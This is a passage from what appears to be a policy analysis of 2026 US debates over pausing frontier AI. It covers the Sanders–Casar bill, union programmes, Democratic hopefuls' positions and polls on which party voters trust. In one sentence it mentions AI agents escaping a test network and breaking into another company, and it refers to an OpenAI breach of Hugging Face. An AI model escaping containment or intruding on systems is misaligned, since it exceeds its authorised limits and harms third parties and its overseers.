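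Sanders listed dangers to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, but his greatest concern was the future of humanity. He complained that Congress was letting companies develop, "without even the most basic safeguards", a product that experts warned could wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The previous December, he had spoken mainly about work and income. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, describes a political strategy built around human survival and a superintelligence ban.

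He also answered the charge of alarmism, saying that the experts' fears might be misplaced and AI might develop safely, but "I would rather be safe than sorry." *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he cited the local votes against data centres as "an unmistakable message" to Congress. Those votes are weak evidence of support for this bill, because a person can oppose a data centre over noise or electricity prices and have no opinion about superintelligence.

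"Better safe than sorry" is a reasonable rule when one mistake would be permanent and the other would only cause delay. It fits the pause well, because if the fears proved wrong, the country would have lost some years of progress and could resume. It fits the permanent ban less well, because a ban that lasted for centuries might deprive humanity of a great deal, although Congress could always repeal it.

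Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when his side will be in the majority. That makes a committee hearing or a vote more likely, but it does not give him 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump would presumably veto the bill if it passed.

### Lost benefits and a new department

Casar responds to worries about losing AI's benefits by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about its potential for "medical breakthroughs". The bill's definition of superintelligence partly supports him. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist is superhuman at only one task, so the bill would not ban it, and researchers could keep building specialised tools below the computing threshold.

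The bill would put at risk the benefits that need larger general models. If the next generation of these models would have helped scientists cure a disease two years sooner, a two-year pause would lead to more deaths, and the sponsors have not tried to estimate how many. Their case depends on the view that an uncontrolled system could kill far more people. Someone who thinks the chance of that is tiny could reasonably reject the bill, even if they agree with everything Sanders says about billionaires.

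The longer the department took to set up, the more the pause would cost. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003, a few months after Congress created it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies and their employees. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to compete for experts with some of the best-paying companies in the world. If "fully staffed" meant filling every post, the pause could last for many years, since few large agencies ever do that.

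A president could also manipulate the condition. One who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, and one who disliked the pause could quickly hire people friendly to the industry and have them issue weak rules. The bill does have one advantage over ordinary regulation, which companies usually benefit from delaying. AI companies would lose money during the pause, so they would want the government to finish its work.

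The sponsors defend a new bureaucracy by comparing AI with other businesses. Casar said that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", and that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for inspectors and licences but a weaker one for the ban, because health departments inspect food trucks so that the trucks can safely stay in business.

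### Sceptics on the left

Some of the AI industry's harshest critics on the left think talk of superintelligence is the industry's own advertising. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise an all-powerful AI and people who dread one share a false premise. Both, they say, help companies sell ordinary automation as something much grander. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest AI models, Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two others made a similar complaint. They wrote that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

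Sanders cites that same open letter in support of his data-centre bill. He also often quotes Musk and Amodei, treating their warnings as admissions. A sceptic would reply that an executive who frightens workers by saying AI will replace all jobs is also promising investors an enormous market.

The events of 2026 have weakened the sceptics' case about what AI can do. Agents that escape from a test network and break into another company have done something dangerous, whether or not they are intelligent. The complaint about priorities holds up better, because Congress has limited time and a senator who spends it on extinction risk has less left for wage theft or workplace surveillance.

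A sceptic could still want to stop the same projects that Sanders does. In a 2024 paper on the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and urged researchers to build tools for well-defined tasks instead. On that view, trying to build superintelligence is bad engineering even if the attempt fails. But the data-centre moratorium would suit most of these critics better than the ban, because they could support its conditions on jobs, electricity bills, pollution and labour standards without believing that superintelligence is possible.

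## Unions and what they ask for on AI

Several union leaders rejected Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data-centre moratorium, despite its condition on labour standards. Most unions want a say in how employers use AI and have asked for much less control over how companies develop it.

### The AFL-CIO's programme

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, published eight principles in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They would require several things of employers and AI companies:

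- Employers would negotiate with unions over new technology before adopting it.
- Workers would get advance notice when AI was going to eliminate jobs or parts of jobs, followed by income support and retraining.
- A person would review automated decisions, and workers could appeal those about hiring, firing, pay, discipline and scheduling.
- Employers would need workers' consent to collect data about them, and AI companies would need consent from artists and writers, and would have to pay them, to train models on their work.
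- Companies whose systems harmed workers or the public would face large financial penalties.

The AFL-CIO also wants AI systems tested before and during use. This resembles the first rung of the ladder, but the tests would cover workplace dangers to workers and the public, such as unsafe instructions, rather than a model's ability to escape human control. None of the eight principles would limit how fast a frontier company could train larger models.

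Delegates used stronger language at the federation's convention in June 2026. *Resolution 7* (2026) promises to stop "Big Tech billionaires" from releasing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies", and calls for working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop AI. The word "whether" could cover halting development, but the resolution's AI programme does not include a halt. It asks for protective laws in every state, a stronger safety net and bargaining over AI at work.

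### A human operator in the vehicle

The Teamsters, whose members include truck and delivery drivers, want laws that require a person in self-driving vehicles. In California they backed AB 2286, a bill to require a trained human operator behind the wheel of autonomous trucks. Chris Griswold, a union vice-president, said it was "not a ban on self-driving technology", according to Teamsters Joint Council 7's *California Teamsters, Elected Officials Announce Reintroduction of AV Human Operator Bill*. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed the bill in 2024. In 2025 the union endorsed AB 33, which would require an operator in autonomous vehicles delivering goods to homes and businesses, according to Air Freight News' *Teamsters endorse autonomous vehicle bill AB 33* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the union also backed a Massachusetts bill that would effectively forbid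 rides without a human on board.

Griswold was right that companies could have kept developing the technology under AB 2286. But they want driverless trucks mainly to save on drivers' wages, and the bill would have removed most of that saving. So a rule about how a product is used can discourage its development without forbidding it, at least when the product has one main purpose.

In August 2026 the California Teamsters sued several state agencies over new rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The union said around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the rules (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). That figure comes from a party to the lawsuit. Even if it is right, the remedy the Teamsters want is not on the ladder of demands, because it regulates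 one use of AI and not frontier models.

### The teachers' union and the call for a pause

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) represents 1.875 million people, including teachers, nurses and public employees, according to AFT (2026). In July 2026 it adopted a resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that goes further than the AFL-CIO's programme on several points. The resolution calls for a legally enforceable right for workers to negotiate over AI at every stage, from evaluating a product to monitoring its use. It commits the union to fight for workers' right to refuse unsafe or untested systems that an employer introduced without consulting them. It also calls for taxes on AI profits and data-centre operations, and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. It does not call for a pause in frontier development.

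The AFT also spent months negotiating directly with Microsoft over a standard for AI in schools. They announced the standard, which includes legally enforceable protections, on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic (AFT, 2026).

On 1 December the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for "an immediate pause on the development and deployment" of frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), she wrote that the pause should last until enforceable, independently verified safeguards were in place. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human direction.

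The head of one large union has endorsed a pause on frontier AI, but she did so in her own name. The July resolution is still the fullest statement of what the union's delegates have voted for. Her wording also leaves room for dispute, because a company could say that none of its models poses a catastrophic risk.

Unions had already endorsed a conditional halt to superintelligence, though less prominently. The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March. But SAG-AFTRA had other reasons to sign, such as the Declaration's principles on data rights and deceptive chatbots. The AFL-CIO did not repeat the call for a halt in its AI programme three months later.

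Both conventions met before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, so their resolutions are weak evidence of what delegates would have wanted by the autumn. The resolutions may still bind unions for some time, because the AFL-CIO's convention set the federation's agenda for the next five years, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

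Weingarten wants a pause mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* reported that in September she had already said warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". She mentions workers' economic security, but argues chiefly that no company should decide alone how much risk everyone must accept. Because her union already requires AI companies to accept binding, independently checked commitments before they enter a classroom, she thinks the government should demand the same of frontier developers.

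In a September letter to the treasury secretary, she also warned that the AI industry's debts threatened her members' retirement savings. That concern is somewhat at odds with an immediate pause, which would probably cause AI companies' share prices to fall sharply. She could reply that the fall will be worse if the companies borrow for another two years first.

The day after Weingarten's statement, CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) argued for a different moratorium, which would keep AI out of the state's schools until teachers had training and California had stronger privacy laws. Frontier companies could keep training models under this moratorium, so a union member who supports "a pause on AI" may not have frontier development in mind.

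### Data centres and the building trades

On 16 April 2026 Sanders appeared with the leaders of several large unions and pressed for his data-centre moratorium. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, said that "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place". But according to AFT's account of the event, the union leaders' main message was that AI had already arrived and workers needed a say in decisions about it.

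Two months later, at the AFL-CIO's convention in Minneapolis, other leaders opposed the moratorium. The building trades, which include electricians and other construction workers, see data centres as a source of well-paid jobs. Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities would need them. At the same convention, Jamie Brown, the president of National Nurses United, accused billionaires of having "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us". Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) describes both positions.

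An electrician can earn wages from a data centre this year, while a nurse fears a loss that may come later or not at all. A federation that represents both will find it easiest to agree on demands that require little sacrifice from either, such as bargaining rights and notice of layoffs. Data centres are one of the main reasons electricity demand is rising, which *Resolution 7* calls "a tremendous opportunity to organize". The resolution also asks for faster permits for energy projects.

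A halt to frontier AI would hurt the building trades less than the moratorium, because companies could keep building data centres for hospitals and universities, the kind Lynch defended. There would still be fewer construction jobs, since AI companies build their largest data centres to train and run ever larger models. Advocates of a halt could offer the same workers jobs on the power grid, which the AFL-CIO already wants to modernise and expand, but neither the sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill nor Weingarten has made that offer prominent.

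### From job fears to a halt

Someone who fears for their job could come to support a halt to AI development, reasoning that workers would be safer if nobody built the next generation. Each new generation of AI can do work that the last one could not, and a union contract covers only the tasks that people foresaw when they signed it. About nine in ten American workers have no union to negotiate one. Their employers can automate freely, and companies with union contracts then lose business to these cheaper competitors.

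But Congress could protect many of the jobs unions are worried about without stopping anyone from building more powerful AI. It could require a driver in every truck, or months of notice before an employer replaces staff with software. In March 2026 Hawley and the Democrat Tammy Baldwin introduced a bill to make railways keep using people to inspect tracks while they gradually adopt automated inspection (Sen. Josh Hawley's office's *Senators Hawley and Baldwin Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026)). Under that bill, track inspectors would keep their work even if AI became much more powerful.

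A halt might also fail to save the jobs that worry unions most. Companies are already testing self-driving trucks, which do not require superintelligence, and a pause on the largest training runs would not stop those tests. AFSCME, a union of public employees, complained in August that officials with budget shortfalls were using existing AI tools as an excuse to cut jobs (*Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026)). Those officials would still have the same tools and shortfalls during a pause.

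The argument works better for office workers. Their jobs combine many tasks, and employers may still need them because current models do some of those tasks badly. A more capable general model could end that need, and a rule like the one requiring human drivers would be hard to write for accountants or programmers. Even so, what these workers need is slower adoption, and a government could tax or restrict replacing workers with AI without limiting research.

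Unions have a stronger reason to want a halt, though their programmes do not spell it out. A contract protects workers because they can strike, and a strike is a threat only if the employer needs them. If AI could do nearly every job, unions would lose the power to enforce notice periods and bargaining rights, and would depend on politicians to protect workers whom business no longer needed. Even someone who does not expect AI to kill anyone therefore has a reason to stop before it reaches that point.

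Some union leaders would rather share the gains from AI. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has pressed for a 32-hour week, and Axios noted that some AI advocates think the technology could make one possible. The AFT's proposed tax on AI profits would raise money for schools and pensions. Both ideas depend on AI continuing to make the economy richer, although existing models might be enough for that.

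### Hawley and the Teamsters

Unions have traditionally supported Democrats, but a union demand for a halt would not necessarily become a Democratic issue. Network exit polls found that the Democratic lead among voters from union households fell from 18 points in 2012 to about 8 in 2024. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, spoke at the Republican convention in 2024, and his union did not endorse a presidential candidate. Bloomberg Government's *Teamsters Chief Makes Star Turn at Senate Hearing on Labor Law* reports that his standing among Republicans then rose sharply. These shifts suggest that Republicans can win union voters, but they began before AI was a major issue, so they are not evidence that AI would help Republicans win more of them.

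O'Brien's dealings with Hawley have produced legislation. In January 2025 Hawley pitched a labour bill at a dinner with O'Brien and four other Republican senators, according to Axios' *GOP fight coming over labor unions* (2025). NOTUS reported that the Teamsters helped him write it. The Faster Labor Contracts Act would let arbitrators set the terms of a new union's first contract if its employer did not reach an agreement in time. It passed the House on 9 June 2026 through a discharge petition, a procedure that lets a majority of members force a vote against their leaders' wishes (Sen. Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley Applauds House Passage of Faster Labor Contracts Act* (2026)). Some Republicans must have signed the petition, because their party controlled the House.

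A week later, at the Teamsters' convention in Las Vegas, Hawley attacked AI "cheerleaders" (Axios, *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026)). Another Republican senator, Bernie Moreno of Ohio, also shares the union's fears about driverless trucks. He called them bad policy and asked, "would you fly a plane with no pilots?" (*Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025)).

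The alliance is still small. Only two other Republican senators had cosponsored Hawley's labour bill by late June, and at most eight supported it, according to CHRO Association (2026), an employers' group that opposes it. The alliance shows that Republicans will help unions protect drivers and negotiate contracts, which is a much smaller step than stopping frontier AI.

Unions have also criticised Democrats. Lynch called an executive order on AI from Newsom "not helpful" because it offered more research when she wanted action. The Great American AI Act, proposed by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state AI laws. Weingarten and Nelson answered "Hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry, according to AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. Ryan (2026), in *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO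 Says*, reports that data the AFL-CIO released in May showed workers trusted unions more than either party to push for AI policies that protect them. The federation has an interest in that finding, but if it is right, a party could gain credibility on AI by winning unions' support.

O'Brien is the union leader best placed to persuade Republicans, but so far he has asked them for drivers in vehicles, not for a pause. Weingarten has asked for a pause, but she leads a teachers' union that Republicans have spent years attacking. Her call could still find some sympathy on the populist right, since she signed the same declaration as Bannon and spoke at the same Assembly in September. Republican senators would probably find it easier to support a pause if O'Brien asked for one.

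## How Democratic leaders and presidential hopefuls have answered calls for a pause

Randi Weingarten, whose union usually backs Democrats, answered the question of a pause in December, but the Democrats who may run for president in 2028 spent the summer avoiding it. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None endorsed it, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*).

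About half of the Democratic leaders and presidential hopefuls asked about a pause did not reply, including Gavin Newsom, former vice-president Kamala Harris and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to the push for a data-centre moratorium that she leads in the House, but declined to comment on halting AI itself. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, said AI should develop according to the principles of Pope Leo's encyclical on the subject. Cory Booker of New Jersey and Chris Van Hollen cited a bill that would make data centres cover their own energy costs, a requirement that would not limit which models companies could train.

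Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting: "A pause is fine — but then what?" He thought the real issue was whether the country would use the time to plan for its energy needs. His question also applies to safety, because a pause only delays the danger if nobody learns more about controlling these systems in the meantime. Sanders did not publish his own answer until September, when he proposed a new department that would write rules before the pause ended.

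Hardly anyone criticised Sanders, so the hopefuls probably saw a risk in both opposing and supporting a pause. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called it "a big strategic error" for Democrats not to own the issue, and asked what would happen if Vance endorsed a data-centre moratorium before most of them did. He suspected they were waiting for the midterm results. Futurism (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that party strategists had advised candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, so money may have been one reason for their caution.

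### September: from silence to proposals

Coxon's resignation on 8 September ended much of the silence. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites a count of 22 politicians, 19 of them Democrats, who replied to Coxon's post within a day by calling for legislation.

Khanna asked for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, with criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Buttigieg said on television that Sunday that "of course" AI posed a threat to humanity, and he made the same two comparisons. The two comparisons imply different rules for AI. American regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, but they do not stop the manufacturer from designing the next one. They must license a nuclear reactor before anyone builds it, which for AI would mean approval before training. Khanna's penalties would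 apply to release, so his plan is closer to aviation and would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

Chris Murphy of Connecticut accused AI companies of "a blind race to build a death machine first", but he wanted a regulatory system that "allows the research to continue". JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, demanded immediate action from the industry and Washington, but did not propose a specific remedy in his opening statement. On 9 September, Newsom signed two California bills to strengthen independent assessments and audits of AI models.

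House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called a meeting of his members for 15 September to debate what to do, Basu reported. Obama was already privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

Ruben Gallego's select committee would have subpoena power, so it could compel AI executives to testify. Altman declined to attend Hawley's hearing later that month, which would have been harder under subpoena. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also wanted a bipartisan select committee, to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Such a committee is easy for senators to support because it doesn't commit them to any particular demand, but it could still gather the evidence that a later Congress would need for a halt.

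Van Hollen was more specific, asking in a letter for federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models. But a senator's letter has no legal force, so OpenAI could refuse or choose which models to show.

### New priorities after the midterms

During the campaign, the hopefuls' talk about technology grew much faster than their support for a pause. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes an analysis of 21 possible candidates, done for Reset Tech, a non-profit that campaigns for technology regulation. The candidates' mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October. Technology also became the second most common topic in their press releases, after jobs and the economy. But the mentions were concentrated on data centres and phone bans in schools, which a governor can campaign on without having a view on frontier AI.

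After the election, as Democrats decided what to do with their majorities, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer on 19 November about the race for Senate majority leader. He named affordability, accountability and AI safety as the priorities on which Democrats should prove themselves before 2028 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the next leader to take office with a plan that included independent evaluations, protection against cyber and biological threats, and clear rules for AI companies. He also suggested a select committee, which he thought would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust".

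Few Democrats have said as openly as Hickenlooper that they want to claim the issue. Most of his programme concerns disclosure and testing, but he also asked his colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement. The effect of a ban would depend heavily on how that term is defined, as it would for the similar principle in the Pro-Human Declaration.

The next day, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails.

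### Slotkin's pause and the atomic committee

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan went further than Hickenlooper on 6 December, calling for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Sanders, a socialist with a safe seat, had already asked for the first two. Slotkin is a former CIA analyst from a state that Trump won in 2024, and she presents the pause as a matter of national security. Opponents will find it harder to dismiss a pause as a left-wing cause if she keeps arguing for it.

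Slotkin's chip ban partly answers the objection that a pause would help China. Amodei has said he would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global", which he thinks unlikely. Otherwise, he wants export controls and better security to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies", Newsweek reported. Slotkin would combine a similar restraint on China with a stricter one at home. Like Bannon's quarantine, her chip ban would only gain time, so it supports a pause of a year or two better than an indefinite one.

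Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the federal government had any legal mechanism to mandate an industry-wide pause. Congress could pass a bill to create one, but Trump would almost certainly veto it, so Slotkin's pause is more useful as a campaign position for 2028 than as a plan for 2027.

Her other proposal has better prospects. On Substack, Slotkin (2026) called for a joint committee of both chambers and both parties with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. A committee cannot pass a law by itself, but unlike most joint committees today, the atomic committee could write bills in its field and send them to both chambers. Officials also had to keep it informed about secret work. An AI committee with the same powers could keep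 a bill from getting stuck between competing committees in each chamber.

The atomic committee is a much better precedent for oversight than for a halt. During its first twenty years, the United States went from a handful of nuclear bombs to more than 30,000, and the committee's early chairman, Brien McMahon, pushed hard for the hydrogen bomb. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after critics complained that it had come to promote the industry it was supposed to oversee. An AI committee could do the same, because its members would gain importance as the industry grew. Slotkin praises the country's experience of "putting left and right limits" around nuclear technology, but those limits governed who could build it and how, and did not stop the government from building more.

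### Where the possible candidates stand

Each statement below dates from between August and December 2026, and the third column gives the rung it comes closest to.

| Possible candidate | Statement or action | Closest rung | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin | 6 December: pause the most advanced models, new data centres and chip sales to China | Pause | Popli |
| Ro Khanna | 9 September: create a federal agency and punish the release of uncertified models | Federal approval | Beeton |
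| Pete Buttigieg | 13 September: regulate AI federally, as with nuclear energy or aviation | Federal approval | Beeton |
| Chris Van Hollen | September: open OpenAI's models to federal safety reviews | Between testing and approval | Basu |
| Gavin Newsom | 9 September: signed bills on independent assessments and audits | Disclosure and testing | Beeton |
| Mark Kelly | November: safeguards, and independent examiners inside the companies | Disclosure and testing | Mills |
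| Chris Murphy | 9 September: a regulatory system that lets research continue | Unspecified, but below a pause | Beeton |
| JB Pritzker | September: immediate action from the industry and Washington | Unspecified | Beeton |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | August: leads the data-centre moratorium; no comment on halting AI | Slowdown, indirectly | Axios |
| Cory Booker | August: make data centres pay their own energy costs | None | Axios |
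| Rahm Emanuel | August: a pause is "fine", but what comes after it? | None | Axios |
| Kamala Harris | August: did not reply | None | Axios |

Ocasio-Cortez's position is the hardest to classify. Her bill would probably slow frontier AI, though it does not mention any models. She could endorse a pause without changing much of her argument, while Newsom and Buttigieg, to do the same, would have to explain why audits or licences were no longer enough.

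### Democrats who oppose a halt

Murphy thinks regulation can make AI research safe while it continues. George Whitesides, a founder of the House AI safety caucus, similarly wants "smart, targeted solutions" that protect the public and let innovation thrive. Both assume that rules can keep up with the technology, which people who want a pause doubt. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve and how quickly a government can learn to test it.

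Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) describes another camp of Democrats, who wanted the party to embrace AI to beat China and gain the jobs that data centres bring. That was nine months before Coxon resigned, and the camp has probably shrunk since. Its argument about jobs still has support in the building trades, whose members would lose work under both Slotkin's and Sanders's plans.

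Some people who dislike the AI companies also oppose a pause. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. They suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because the companies were spending money so quickly. A joint slowdown could save both companies a lot of money on training, but as with Sacks's similar charge, a selfish motive would not make the warnings false. Wimbish and Dayen also agree with Trump that existing laws are enough, although they would presumably enforce them much more aggressively.

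### The contest over the party's programme

*The fight to shape Democrats' 2028 AI policy*, a December article in Transformer, describes a wave of campaigns and movements trying to influence the newly confident party. Some had started before the election. In July, former Obama and Biden officials launched the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a centre-left view of AI and planned listening sessions around the country, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). On 13 November, another Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, began looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028, the Daily Sitka Sentinel reported in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

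Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, is trying to get Democrats to agree on a position. He told Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs".

In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between congressional Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Progressives also disagreed among themselves. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that some at a conference in April argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control. People who want the public to have its own AI have a reason to oppose a halt that would stop both public and private laboratories.

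The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, has taken up the fear of AI that improves itself. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the potential threat from automated AI research serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, but it proposes a committee, much like Gallego's and Slotkin's. Democrats currently find it easier to agree on a body to study the danger than on specific prohibitions.

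Trahan offers a more detailed programme. She argues that the next president will inherit whatever foundation Congress builds in the next two years, and that the rules in her original FRONTIER Act, once the most Democrats could hope for, are now the minimum. Her updated version would give independent evaluators inside access to the largest companies and require developers to report near misses. It would also let the government order corrections or pause models when a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately.

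This power to pause models falls short of the fourth rung, because the government would use it against one developer at a time and only after a failure. But if evaluators found that no company could control its next generation of models, officials could use the power against every company in turn. Democrats who would never vote for a general moratorium might vote to create this power. They would have to trust officials to use it, however, and a president who shared Trump's views could prevent them from using it.

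Trahan also says California has disproved the claim that guardrails would make America lose its lead over China. The state's frontier AI law has been in force since January, and many of the top companies are still there. That is reasonable evidence about the effects of disclosure rules, which cost a large company little, but almost none about the effects of a pause.

### What Democrats did when they had power

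A Republican might say that Democrats object to fast AI development only because Trump favours it. If so, their interest in a pause would end once a Democrat became president. Their record before Trump's return gives some indication of whether this is true.

In October 2023 Biden signed an order requiring companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry. Democrats were regulating frontier AI more than a year before Trump returned to office. But the order gave officials no power to stop a model, and Biden had not sought a pause after an open letter called for one that March. In his last week as president he signed another order to speed up the construction of AI data centres on federal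 land. Harris told a London audience in November 2023 that she and Biden rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, a phrase Whitesides now uses to argue against a ban.

California's Democratic legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Nancy Pelosi and Khanna had also opposed the bill.

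A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of a dangerous model. The audit bills he signed in September 2026 brought California law closer to the bill he had vetoed.

The order of these events does not fit the charge of partisanship very well. Newsom signed SB 53 while Trump was president, yet it was weaker than SB 1047, which he had vetoed under Biden. His position hardened after the breaches and warnings of 2026. Khanna changed even more, from opposing SB 1047 to demanding criminal penalties for developers who release uncertified models.

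In their 2024 platform, Republicans pledged to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they called dangerous and blamed for hindering innovation, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. So a party can evidently mean what it promises while out of power. But Trump only had to sign an order. A Democratic president who had promised a pause would have to get a law through Congress, defend it in court and take the blame if AI companies' share prices collapsed.

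### The effect of being out of the White House

Being in opposition makes it easier for Democrats to demand a pause, because they don't have to negotiate with Xi or answer to people whose pensions depend on technology shares. It also lets them blame Republicans for inaction. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," Slotkin told Time, which she could not say if her own party had held the presidency for the past two years.

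Opposition to Trump does not explain when Democrats changed their minds. Trump had championed fast AI since January 2025, but nineteen months later the presidential hopefuls still would not endorse a pause. They became bolder after Coxon's warning, and after voters had turned against data centres. Pritzker revoked Illinois's tax breaks for data centres, and Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania began attacking "irresponsible" ones. Both moves reversed earlier positions. These governors seem to have been following voters more than reacting to Trump. Following voters is also opportunism, but it would outlast a change of president if voters stayed worried.

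Simple opposition to Trump also doesn't easily explain why 17 Democratic senators asked him to consider a joint pause with China. A treaty with Xi would have been a triumph for him a few weeks before the midterms, though some of the senators may have felt safe asking because they expected him to refuse.

Being in opposition also doesn't explain why so few Democrats have asked for a pause at home. If demanding one carries so little political risk, more of the hopefuls would probably have joined Slotkin. Most have instead proposed audits, reviews and licences, which a Democratic president could plausibly introduce and defend. They may be considering what they would have to do in office in 2029 as well as how to win the 2028 primary.

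Democrats who govern states have made similar choices. Trahan notes that Illinois has the first state law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies. New York has passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres, giving up jobs and tax revenue. Neither law limits what a company may train.

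## What polls show about each party's voters

John Hickenlooper told his colleagues in November that an AI safety plan could help make Democrats the party Americans trust. Polls that autumn conflicted on which party voters trusted on AI. Republicans led 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll reported in Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats 13 points ahead. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from a progressive-aligned polling group, gave them a nine-point lead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters in mid-September, but only subscribers can see the party figures. AP-NORC had Democrats ahead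 by only two points, and more people trusted neither party than trusted either one.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Two other polls help explain the spread. Fox News (2026) asked the question in April, and almost everyone chose a party. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* let people say that the parties were about the same or that they weren't sure.

| Poll | Interviews | Question, as reported | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
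|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 17–20 April, 1,001 registered voters | Which party would better handle AI | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| NYT/Siena, via Rothschild | Published 15 September, voters | Which party they trust more to handle AI | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Which party they trust to do a better job handling AI | 23% | 21% | Neither 39%, both equally about 17% |
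| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 29 September, registered voters | Which party can do a better job handling AI | 42% | 29% | "No difference", if volunteered, 13%; no opinion 16% |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October, adults | Whether they trust Democrats or "Trump and Republicans" on AI | 32% | 23% | Neither or unsure 44% |
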